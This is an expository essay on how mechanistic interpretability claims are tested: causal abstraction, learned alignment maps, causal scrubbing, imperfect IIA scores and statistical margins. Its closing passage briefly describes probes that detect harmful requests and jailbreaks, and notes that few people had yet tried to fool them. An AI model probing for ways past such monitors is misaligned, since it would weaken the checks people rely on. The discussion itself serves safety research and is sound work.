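A rotation is only one kind of alignment map. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable function that can be inverted, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, examines what happens if researchers allow every such function. Its theorem says that any algorithm for a task can then match any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

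- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, even if the list never ends.
- No two inputs give the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input from its activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and set the activations to values that make the network give that output. Hypothesis 1 could then pass every swap on a network that actually adds b and c first. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail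 in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such a map can be found by training, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. They replaced the rotation with a small invertible neural network. On the equality task, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the more flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, IIA was over 80%. For an algorithm whose only variable was the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too small.

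They also tested the names task on Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from different stages of training. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With flexible maps, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size, even though these models couldn't do the task and so broke the theorem's fifth assumption. A score like this is evidence about the map rather than about how the model finds the right name, because the model doesn't find it.

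### Restricting the search

Researchers who used probes had faced a similar problem, since a powerful probe can memorise the answers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. A trained alignment map can memorise too, although swaps were meant to avoid this problem. Arora and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's control to learned alignment maps in 2024.

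The simplest restriction is to allow only rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, a rotation's IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end, as a useful measure should. But researchers who allow only rotations assume that networks store variables in linear subspaces, and there is growing evidence that networks don't always do so. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss some variables if they allow only rotations, but may find variables that aren't there if they allow any transformation.

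Rotations can also give misleading results. The misleading directions in GPT-2 were linear, and Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise IIA above chance even in untrained equality networks, once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 input numbers. A wider layer gives DAS more random structure to search through, and language models have very wide layers.

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses another safeguard, scoring the map on inputs it wasn't trained on. This catches memorised examples, but the untrained Pythia models still scored 100% on held-out data in Sutter and colleagues' tests. Harder tests change the kind of input. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a model of the same design with random weights. IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the position, while always giving the most common answer would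 score 66%. They could also find a subspace that made the random model say "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". When they moved the subspace they had found in the random model to the new price ranges, contexts and answer words, IIA fell to 0%, while Alpaca's had hardly changed.

That experiment also shows why an untrained network is a good baseline. If the same search does as well on random weights, a high score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. A random rotation is a weaker baseline because it involves no search, so it can't show how much a search could extract from a network that has learned nothing. An untrained network is still an imperfect baseline. In the two smallest Pythia models, which never learn the names task, flexible maps scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations become concentrated in fewer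 directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

Researchers can also report how IIA changes as they make the map more flexible. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start of training, while one- and two-layer maps reached perfect IIA only as training went on. After training, a simpler map was enough, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown. It is still unclear how much flexibility is too much. Probing researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do this for alignment maps.

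## Causal scrubbing and where the tests disagree

The circuits community also has a formal test, which Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*, published on the AI Alignment Forum in 2022. Redwood complained that researchers checked each explanation in a different ad hoc way, as Nanda's team had with the addition network and Wang's team with the names circuit. It wanted a test more like the automatic ones programmers run on software, with a single score for a whole explanation.

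### One scrubbed run

Suppose a network reads three whole numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. It has three middle parts, A, B and C, which all feed a final part, D. The hypothesis is a smaller graph in which A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number shouldn't matter.

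The program starts from an input such as (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "yes", and works backwards from the output:

- D: under the hypothesis, all inputs with the answer "yes" are interchangeable here. The program picks one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
- A: the first number of (8, 0, 4) passes its check, so the program picks another input whose first number passes, say (6, 2, 9). Only the 6 should matter to A, so the other two numbers come from a random input. A might run on (6, 1, 8).
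- B: the second number of (8, 0, 4) fails its check, so B might run on (9, 3, 0).
- C: any input will do, say (0, 7, 2).

D then combines the three results. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be "yes", even though none of the results comes from (5, 6, 7). The program repeats this for many starting inputs and records the average performance, usually measured by the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The hypothesis passes the test if the loss hardly rises.

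In a deeper network, B might feed D both directly and through another part. Redwood therefore unfolds the graph into a tree, with a separate copy of B for each route to the output, and each copy can run on its own input. An ordinary interchange intervention instead replaces B once, for every part that uses its output. The tree also lets researchers state more precise hypotheses, for example that an early head matters only to one particular later head. But the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

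Redwood Research takes its replacement activations from other inputs because "this part doesn't matter" usually means that the part carries no information the task needs about the particular input, and rarely that the network could do without the part. Suppose a network relies on one part but has a backup that takes over when that part outputs zero. Setting the part to zero would make it look useless, while giving it activations from the wrong input would show that the network depends on it.

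### The bracket model

The team tried the method on a three-layer transformer that labels strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The first hypothesis was that two heads compare the counts and a third head checks the order.

After scrubbing, the model kept 88% of its performance, on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is its loss when the right answers are shuffled among the strings. The score rose to 93% when the team added to its explanation that the two counting heads also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. The team could not have told from the 88% score that this detail was missing. A nearly correct description permits nearly the same swaps as a correct one, so its score is only slightly lower.

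The team then added claims about where the heads get their information. The score was 88% with the claims about the counting heads, 84% with those about the third head, and 72% with both. The test with both combined up to 51 different strings in a single run, so small mistakes in the hypothesis had many chances to lower the score.

These percentages are less impressive than they look. Only 26% of the strings were balanced. A model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a 26% chance would have a loss of 0.57, or about 87% on this scale, whereas the 72% hypothesis had a loss of 1.22. The team later conceded that they should probably have reported this comparison, but argued that the result was still meaningful because a scrubbed model stays very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The scrubbed model labeled 82% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always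 answering "unbalanced".

When the team made one version of the claim about the third head more specific, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even though a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so should score lower. The score rose because scrubbing now drew different pieces of the same activation from different strings, which diluted signals that had been pushing the model towards "unbalanced". The team didn't count the higher score as a real improvement.

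### Revising the induction hypothesis

At the second A in "A B … A", an induction head attends to the earlier B and copies it. In the standard explanation, a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer has recorded at B's position that A came just before it. The induction head attends to positions whose keys match its query. Its query depends only on the current token, A, and its keys depend only on the previous-token head. Its values, which it copies, depend only on the tokens themselves.

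Redwood's researchers tested this in a two-layer model with attention heads but no blocks of neurons, on text where copying is often useful. When they fed the induction heads unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They set the higher loss as 0% and the original loss as 100%, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for brackets.

| Hypothesis | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All three |
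|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matches three consecutive tokens instead of one | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplifies three of those heads and scrubs the fourth | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The three simplified heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since every copy of a token looks the same to a first-layer head, the researchers could treat these heads as if they attended only to the current token. They preferred the resulting hypothesis, which scored 86%, to the one that scored 91% because it is more specific about what the heads do.

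The 35% figure shows how much the standard explanation leaves out, even in a tiny model, but it doesn't refute that explanation. Some of the researchers who had described induction heads came fairly close when asked to guess the figure. Redwood Research believed it would have been much harder to reach a hypothesis this precise with ad hoc checks.

The revised hypotheses specify only which connections the induction heads need, and treat everything that travels along those connections as important. The 86% is therefore good evidence about where the heads get their information, but not about what they compute from it.

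Other researchers have since used the test. A commenter on Redwood's post reported scrubbing the modular addition network and finding that the trigonometric explanation held up quite well.

### Swaps that should change nothing

In another comment on the post, Erik Jenner, who was working on a related approach, argued that causal scrubbing and interchange interventions are fundamentally the same idea. In both, researchers write an explanation as a graph, derive swaps from it and try them on the network. Jenner also listed differences between the two methods but later corrected some of them. For example, he had said that causal-abstraction researchers swap only one variable at a time, which is no longer true of their newer papers.

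Interchange interventions can change the network's answer, while Redwood's causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the explanation is correct. Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to decide which inputs are equivalent, not to predict an answer.

This creates a loophole. For example, a hypothesis for the three-number network could be that every part stores everything it receives. Two inputs are then equivalent only if they are identical, so the program can never replace an activation with a different one, and the hypothesis scores 100%. It would fail a test by interchange interventions, because a list of stored numbers doesn't predict "yes" or "no".

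I don't think this is a serious problem for anyone who uses the test as Redwood intended, starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score. But it makes a score hard to interpret unless you know how many swaps the hypothesis permitted.

A reader asked whether the test could include swaps that should change the behaviour. Redwood Research replied that this might be a good idea, but that such swaps could push the model so far from its normal operation that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Allowing swaps only between exactly equivalent inputs also limits the test. If a part encodes a continuous quantity, the program does not swap two inputs whose values are merely close. And if only one text in the dataset has the required combination of names and positions, there is nothing to swap it with.

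### Mechanisms that never reach the output

Both tests measure only the output, so an explanation can pass either one even if it describes a mechanism the network doesn't have. In the extreme case of a network that always answers "yes", a researcher could attribute any computation to its middle layers, and no swap would disprove it.

The same thing can happen in a network that does something useful. Suppose the three-number network has two idle parts, C and E, which each read the third number directly and record whether it is even. Neither affects the answer. A researcher claims that C records whether the third number is even and that E reverses what C holds. If that were true, replacing C's value with one from an input whose third number is odd should change E, but it doesn't, because E doesn't read C. The answer stays the same in both the network and the high-level model, so IIA is still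 100%.

This hypothesis would fail the full causal abstraction condition, which covers every high-level variable, not just the output. Researchers rarely check the intermediate variables because doing so requires an explicit translation from activations to values. Interchange interventions let them avoid that translation.

Perfect IIA is enough to establish causal abstraction when the high-level model has a single intermediate variable, provided that the swaps cover all pairs of inputs and no pattern of activations has to represent two different values. The swap sets the intermediate variable, so only the output can differ between the high-level model and the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proved this case in 2021 for interchange intervention training. With several intermediate variables, a swap at one should also change those that depend on it, and a researcher who checks only the output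 can miss errors in those dependent variables.

### Errors that cancel

Redwood compares a network's average performance before and after scrubbing, while causal-abstraction researchers compare outputs one swap at a time. Suppose a network computes the sine of an angle, and we score it on data where the right answer is always 0. It outputs 0 at 0 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, so its average squared error is 0.5. If scrubbing turns the sine into a cosine, the outputs become 1 and 0. The average error is still 0.5, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though both outputs differ from the original network's.

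Redwood's researchers chose to compare averages because some of a network's behaviour is noise. If they compared every output, they would have to explain even the arbitrary outputs of a network with random weights.

Leaving something out of a hypothesis can also inflate its score, as omitting the negative heads can in the names task. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever it would change the score most. If a few additions change the score a lot, the hypothesis was missing something important. The team hadn't worked out how to do this when the adversary divides the network into different parts than the original hypothesis does.

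### Five copies and a vote

Early interchange experiments changed one high-level variable at a time, and a hypothesis can pass all of these tests and still be wrong. Suppose a network decides whether a number is between 5 and 10 by running five identical checks and taking a majority vote. The possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18.

Under the false hypothesis, two copies check that the number is at least 5, two check that it is at most 10, and one checks both. The answer is "yes" if at least four of the five checks succeed.

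Swapping one copy never changes the network's answer, because the other four outvote it. It never changes the hypothesis's answer either. On 7, all five checks succeed, so at least four still succeed after any swap. On 1 or 18, only two succeed, and one swap can raise that to at most three. The hypothesis therefore has an IIA of 100%.

Swapping two checks at once reveals it. With 1 as the base input, we replace both "at least 5" checks with their values from a run on 18. Under the hypothesis, four checks now succeed and the answer should be "yes". In the network, the two values from 18 are still "no", like the other three, so the answer doesn't change.

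Causal scrubbing also catches the mistake. On the input 7, the program may take an "at least 5" copy from a run on 18, because 18 is also at least 5, but that copy votes "no". Four copies can be swapped this way, and the network answers "yes" in only 11 of the 16 equally likely cases.

### Whether to use the strictest test

Since each test accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects, a cautious researcher could require a hypothesis to pass both, or check every intermediate variable on the unfolded tree. This may not be an improvement, because an explanation usually has to be larger to pass a stricter test, which makes it harder to find and understand. Researchers hope explanations that pass stricter tests will also hold on unfamiliar inputs, but there is little evidence about how far this is true.

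Strict tests can also reject good descriptions. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, while a high-level model runs the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The motion is chaotic, so tiny rounding differences grow until the two outputs are very different, and a test that compares only the final outputs would reject the description. A test that checks each step separately would find only small errors. But if a network runs two copies of a circuit and averages their outputs, this step-by-step test can wrongly accept an explanation that mentions only one copy.

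How strict a test should be depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who plans to edit activations needs to know what happens after an intervention, so a test based on interventions makes sense. An alarm for abnormal behaviour needs an explanation that fits normal inputs and fails on abnormal ones. If the test is too strict, the explanation may have to include the mechanism that should set off the alarm.

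### The next input

Even full causal abstraction depends on which inputs researchers consider. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post whose author had discussed the problem with Geiger and Icard, shows this with a very small two-input network. The network copies the first input to a middle value and then to the output, and the second input has no effect on the output. The researcher considers only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the two inputs are always equal.

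The hypothesis that the second input determines the middle value is false, but it predicts every value correctly on both inputs. It also correctly predicts the output when the researcher sets the middle value by hand, so it meets the definition of an abstraction. On (1, 0), however, it predicts an output of 0, and the network outputs 1.

According to the post, similar definitions have the same problem, including one in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper. The post's author doubts there is an easy fix and calls the problem a fundamental limitation if researchers want to use causal abstraction to explain mechanisms or guarantee behaviour.

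One reader replied that every causal model needs assumptions about its inputs, because for any set of tested inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on all of them and differently on the next. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was mainly that the hypothesis gives the wrong cause even for (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are right.

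Another reader wanted to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, as long as they state the range. Here the range would be cases where the two inputs are equal. The author answered that this restriction would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one.

In this network, a researcher could settle the matter by changing only one of the two inputs. The definition in the puzzle doesn't require this, because it covers only interventions on intermediate variables. With a language model, it may be hard to find or write texts that separate two properties that normally occur together. Redwood Research acknowledges the same limit for causal scrubbing, which can't distinguish two features that always coincide in the dataset.

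In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers on a bracket task with an ambiguous rule. They found that observational tools could predict how the models would behave on inputs unlike those in training. They took this as a challenge to the view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

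## Interpreting an imperfect score

Most hypotheses about trained networks score between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what to conclude if 70% of interchange interventions succeed. The hypothesis might be mostly right or completely misleading.

An imperfect score alone doesn't show how a hypothesis is wrong. On a task with two possible answers, a hypothesis that is exactly right for 40% of swaps and no better than chance for the other 60% would score 70%. A hypothesis about the wrong variable might also score 70% if that variable often has the same value as the one the network uses.

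In the BERT studies, Geiger and colleagues excluded an example from the matching sets they reported if even one swap failed. Newer methods allow a few failures and use the pattern of successes to improve the hypothesis.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

*Bucketing the Good Apples*, by a team that includes Geiger and Icard, shows how this works on a logic task. The team trained GPT-2 Small to read six tokens and say whether a formula is true of them. The formula has three parts:

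- o1: the third and fifth tokens differ.
- o2: the first and sixth tokens differ.
- o3: the second and fourth tokens are the same.

The correct answer is the value of the formula (o1 and o2) or o3. The model got 99.7% of test examples right, but it was trained only on inputs and answers, so it could have learned an equivalent formula, such as (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3).

The team started with a deliberately crude hypothesis, whose only variable is the final answer, and used DAS to find where the model stores that answer. As expected, DAS found it at the end of the prompt. It also found a candidate location earlier in the prompt, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%.

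To see where the 78% came from, the team ran swaps between every pair of inputs in a sample. They drew a graph that joined two inputs if the swap worked in both directions, then searched for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs were joined. "o1 and o2" was false for the inputs in the group they found and true for the rest.

When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer depends only on o3. If researchers swap only between such inputs, a location that stores only o3 will seem to store the answer. If all three parts are false for the base input, and the source has o1 and o2 true but o3 false, the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the answer to "true". But if the location stores only o3, the answer stays "false", because o3 is false on both inputs.

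If o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, independently of one another, two random inputs differ on "o1 and o2" in 3/8 of cases. If the location stored only o3, half of those swaps would fail, giving an IIA of 1 − 3/16, or 81%, close to the 78% the team measured. The location therefore probably held o3 rather than "o1 and o2", even though the score made the hypothesis look mostly right.

The team added "o1 and o2" to the hypothesis and repeated the procedure. DAS found one location where the new variable had a nearly perfect IIA, and an earlier one where it matched only partially. When the team grouped the inputs by the results of swaps at the earlier location, the groups corresponded to the value of o1, so they split the variable into o1 and o2. After two rounds, the hypothesis included the whole formula instead of only the answer. The nearly perfect match for "o1 and o2" also favours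 this formula over the equivalent one, which never computes that value.

Used this way, interchange interventions help researchers discover a hypothesis as well as test it, because the failed swaps point to a missing variable. This brings causal abstraction closer to the exploration that Nanda recommends. But the paper's claim to recover the hypothesis "from scratch" is somewhat overstated, because the team had designed the task and so could compare the groups with o1, o2 and o3. On an unfamiliar task, a researcher would have to look through the groups and guess what their members have in common.

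Finally, the team trained classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. If nothing predicts membership, the groups may be an accident of the sample. On the logic task, classifiers worked with either the truth values of the three parts or features from a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct activations from a few of many features.

### High scores within a group

The team next tried two models they hadn't trained. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer", then asked who filled a particular container. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the relevant sentence and uses that position to look up the name. When the team swapped the whole activation vector at the end of the prompt in layer 15, only 24% of pairs worked in both directions.

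The group consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one. IIA was 90% on those four positions alone, and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier using sparse autoencoder features. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already noticed, by checking each position, that the hypothesis fails for sentences in the middle. The new method revealed the same pattern using only the swaps.

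The other model was Llama-3.1-8B, and the task was to change its answer about which language people speak in a city. The team used a version of DAS that is also designed to leave the city's other attributes, such as its country and time zone, unchanged. On new examples, IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting the inputs produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%.

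Those two scores are much weaker evidence than they look. If both cities are English-speaking, the swap shouldn't change the language, so a subspace with no effect on the model would also pass. The team correctly concludes that the subspace doesn't represent language in general, but the 98% doesn't show that it represents English either. The logic task has a similar weakness because the answer is always "true" when "o1 and o2" is true, so swaps among those inputs test very little.

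In the Gemma group, by contrast, most swaps should change the answer to a name from another sentence, so the 90% score is informative. How much a high score for a selected group means depends on how many of its swaps were supposed to change the output and how many inputs were left out.

### Using different hypotheses for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues start from several simple hypotheses instead of one. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly, and used DAS to test which numbers it had added by each layer. Up to layer 4, they could find all three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between those layers, every informative hypothesis fit partially. The hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers fit better than the same hypothesis about the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 can't attend to the third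 number while it processes the second.

When the network is adding several numbers, a middle layer appears to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. The combined model therefore assigns each input to one hypothesis. For some inputs, the network has already added the first two numbers, and for others it still holds one of the numbers separately. Inputs that fit neither description are assigned to the trivial hypothesis that the network computes the total. This hypothesis is always right because it doesn't specify the steps.

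A researcher can raise IIA by explaining fewer inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues also report strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial hypothesis. In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations of hypotheses explained more inputs than single hypotheses did when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single hypotheses explained at most about half of them with perfect IIA, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%.

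Some improvement is unsurprising, since a combination has more hypotheses to choose from. The algorithm that builds the groups also scores only swaps between inputs in the same group, but in the other logic task, the swaps that exposed the missing variable were between groups. And the algorithm doesn't require the inputs in a group to share anything a person could describe.

When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the required IIA to 80%, every single hypothesis on the logic task covered all 64 inputs. The hypotheses included variables from two procedures. One works out the expression inside the brackets and then applies the "not" in front, if there is one. The other first moves the "not" inside the brackets, using De Morgan's law. This may be the most useful result for readers of IIA scores, because it shows that an IIA of 80% on this task would not help them choose between the two procedures.

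### Many explanations with perfect scores

Even an IIA of 100% may not narrow the possibilities to one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for rival explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

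They first worked as circuits researchers do, looking for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They then asked which logic gates the neurons in each part could represent. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Next, they worked as causal-abstraction researchers do, trying to match two algorithms with groups of neurons. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, in 159 ways in total.

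As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm approach. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The counts partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues define a separate explanation. If the same algorithm fits two different sets of neurons, they count two incompatible explanations, although the network might store a value twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise they added, so few experiments could rule out an explanation. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But a larger network they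 trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

Sutter and colleagues had shown that very flexible alignment maps can match any algorithm to a network. The XOR result is more worrying in one respect, because each variable was matched with an ordinary group of neurons, without a learned transformation. Even when a hypothesis gets a perfect score, then, rival hypotheses might pass the same test. In the first logic task, for example, it would be worth searching for "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3" as well, even though the team found a nearly perfect match for "o1 and o2".

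Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. If they want to know which algorithm it runs, they can't just choose the smallest circuit, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest checking an explanation against several criteria and using stricter tests, based on causal abstraction, that would account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

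*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids part of the problem by testing whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. The method changes parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, then compares the resulting activations. On the names task, its similarity score averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which had found different circuits in the two families. If researchers find an explanation of a small Pythia model, it might therefore also apply to a larger one.

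### How far a sample can be trusted

Researchers usually measure IIA on a sample of swaps, so the score also contains some luck. If they fix the number of swaps in advance and draw them at random, a standard formula, Hoeffding's bound, gives a margin of error:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of swaps and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With δ at 5%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point requires about 18,400.

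The formula no longer holds if researchers watch the score and stop when it looks good, because every look gives them another chance of a lucky score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a statistical method that gives margins for every sample size that all hold at once. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible looks, with larger shares for the early ones. Researchers can then stop at any time, but the margin is wider. After 738 swaps, it is 11 points instead of 5.

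A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, so the method rules out any value for which this happens. It works best when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds. In Asiaee's experiments, it needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simpler version.

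In one of these experiments, Asiaee restored groups of heads in corrupted runs of GPT-2 Small on the names task and measured how much of the logit difference came back. A 13-head circuit recovered 97% of it. Establishing that the true figure was at least 90% took 102 runs, compared with 1,875 using the simpler method. A circuit of only three name mover heads also recovered 96%. Name movers are the last heads in the circuit, so restoring them doesn't test the steps before them, however precisely the recovery is measured.

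The margin also applies only to the kind of swap the researcher chose. Asiaee compressed a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then compared it with the original under matching swaps. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of the 256 neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The choice of metric made a detectable difference only with severe swaps. Miller and colleagues had already found that circuit scores depend on the ablation method, and Asiaee cites an analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard that found further problems with variance and reliability.

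Searching through many candidates makes luck a bigger problem. If a researcher computes a 95% range for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, about seven of the ranges could miss the true value, and the most impressive head's range is more likely than most to be one of them. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of candidates.

Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by giving those swaps less weight in the average, so the score still describes the original mix of swaps. In a small comparison with five runs per method, this took more swaps than random sampling did. Showing that a poor explanation was below 70% took a median of 118 swaps, compared with 88 for random sampling. Confirming that a good one was above 90% took 3,800, compared with 1,217.

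Asiaee says that none of this shows whether the metric measures the right thing. One could calculate a very narrow range around 100% for each of the 159 matches in the XOR network.

### Testing the metrics

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tests the metrics on cases where the correct explanation is known. The researchers used ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, an old computer processor and a compiled transformer. For each system, they wrote a correct explanation and incorrect ones. They compared more than thirty metrics, and only those based on causal abstraction reliably distinguished the correct explanations from the incorrect ones.

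Some other metrics did better than IIA. In six smaller experiments, each built around one flaw in an explanation, IIA detected two of the flaws, while a new metric called causal abstraction error (CAE) detected all six. CAE can check intermediate variables as well as the output, and it can set several variables at once. It also disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If this changes the result, the explanation has left out something important. Without this last check, CAE missed two of the six flaws.

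The researchers designed both CAE and the six flaws. We also don't know how well CAE would work on a language model, where researchers usually have to learn the alignment map and rarely have the explicit translation from activations to values that CAE needs. Disturbing the supposedly irrelevant parts can also put a system into states it would never normally reach, which made a correct explanation look worse in one experiment. Still, the results are a good reason to ask, when an explanation has a high IIA, whether anyone tested the parts it ignores.

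The researchers also measured how many interventions it takes to catch a rare mistake. They compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and wrote an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. In a list of ten numbers, this happens a tenth of the time. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, and depended on how rare the mistake was rather than on the complexity of the transformer.

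For most of the simulated systems, 30 interventions were enough to expose an incorrect explanation. But 30 random tests have a 95% chance of including a failure only if the explanation fails in at least about 10% of cases. If it fails in 1% of cases, 100 tests would include no failures more than a third of the time, and about 300 tests would be needed for a 95% chance of finding one.

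## What each side asks for before believing a claim

Statistics can show how well an explanation did on a test, but researchers still have to decide which tests it must pass before they believe it. Nanda, from the circuits community, discusses this in long posts of advice for newcomers to the field, which cover topics from time management to negative results. Causal-abstraction researchers have set out their standards mainly in methods papers, a tutorial-style post for the Stanford AI Lab and a short talk by Geiger. These explain how to run a test but offer little guidance on how long to pursue an idea or when to drop it.

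### Nanda's advice on doubting results

Nanda's impression is that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because its authors never tested a simple, boring explanation for their results.

He recommends specific habits that get stricter as a project goes on. He doesn't think it helps much to tell people to be more sceptical, because researchers who aren't sceptical enough feel as if they are just doing research. During exploration, he thinks they can rely on a few striking examples and even believe something false for a while, provided they keep trying to refute it. He also advises asking colleagues or a language model for other explanations, since most of the probability should normally go to "something I haven't thought of yet".

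Once researchers have a hypothesis to test, Nanda wants quantitative evidence. If they must use case studies, they should pick them at random, because it is easy to cherry-pick without noticing. The exception is a claim that something exists, which needs only one good example.

He also asks whether each result was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. If two explanations seem equally likely at first, and a result had a 90% chance under the first and a 30% chance under the second, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of the first. A result with a 90% chance under both would leave the odds unchanged, even though the researcher's preferred explanation predicted it. The swap that changed Rome to Paris left the odds unchanged for the same reason.

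Nanda wants researchers to publish negative results and discuss the main limitations of their work. He thinks far less of a paper if he notices a serious limitation that the authors left out. He says he has had only positive feedback on his own negative results, though a beginner without his reputation might get a worse response.

None of this requires a particular kind of experiment. A reader asked Nanda whether "mechanistic" work needs causal evidence, such as showing that changing a feature predictably changes the model's behaviour. He answered that he treats using a model's internals and being rigorous as separate axes. He cares about both, and considers causal intervention one powerful form of rigor.

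Nobody else can audit a researcher's personal scepticism. Readers can check the experiments in a paper, but they can't see which explanations the researcher rejected or how hard they tried to disprove the one they kept. Nanda suggests keeping a running document of everything one believes about a project, with the hypotheses, experiments and results behind each belief. Publishing that document would help, but it would still contain only the alternatives its author had thought of. An interchange intervention test is easier to audit because anyone with the network, the high-level model and the alignment map can rerun it.

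### Geiger's demand for causal evidence

In 2023, Geiger told an audience, as "hot takes", that probes, visualisations and certain attribution methods don't identify the mechanisms researchers are looking for, and that almost everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction.

Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". His team had used them to detect harmful requests, including ones with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The probes worked on new jailbreaks because activations early in the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model went on to help. When the interviewer mentioned a success rate of 99.9%, Nanda said the figure was technically true but would impress people more than it should, because few people had yet had a chance to try to fool the probes.

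Geiger's objection doesn't apply to a probe used as a detector, because a detector only has to give the right answer. It doesn't matter whether the rest of the network uses the same information. The objection would apply if someone claimed that the probe had found the mechanism behind refusals.

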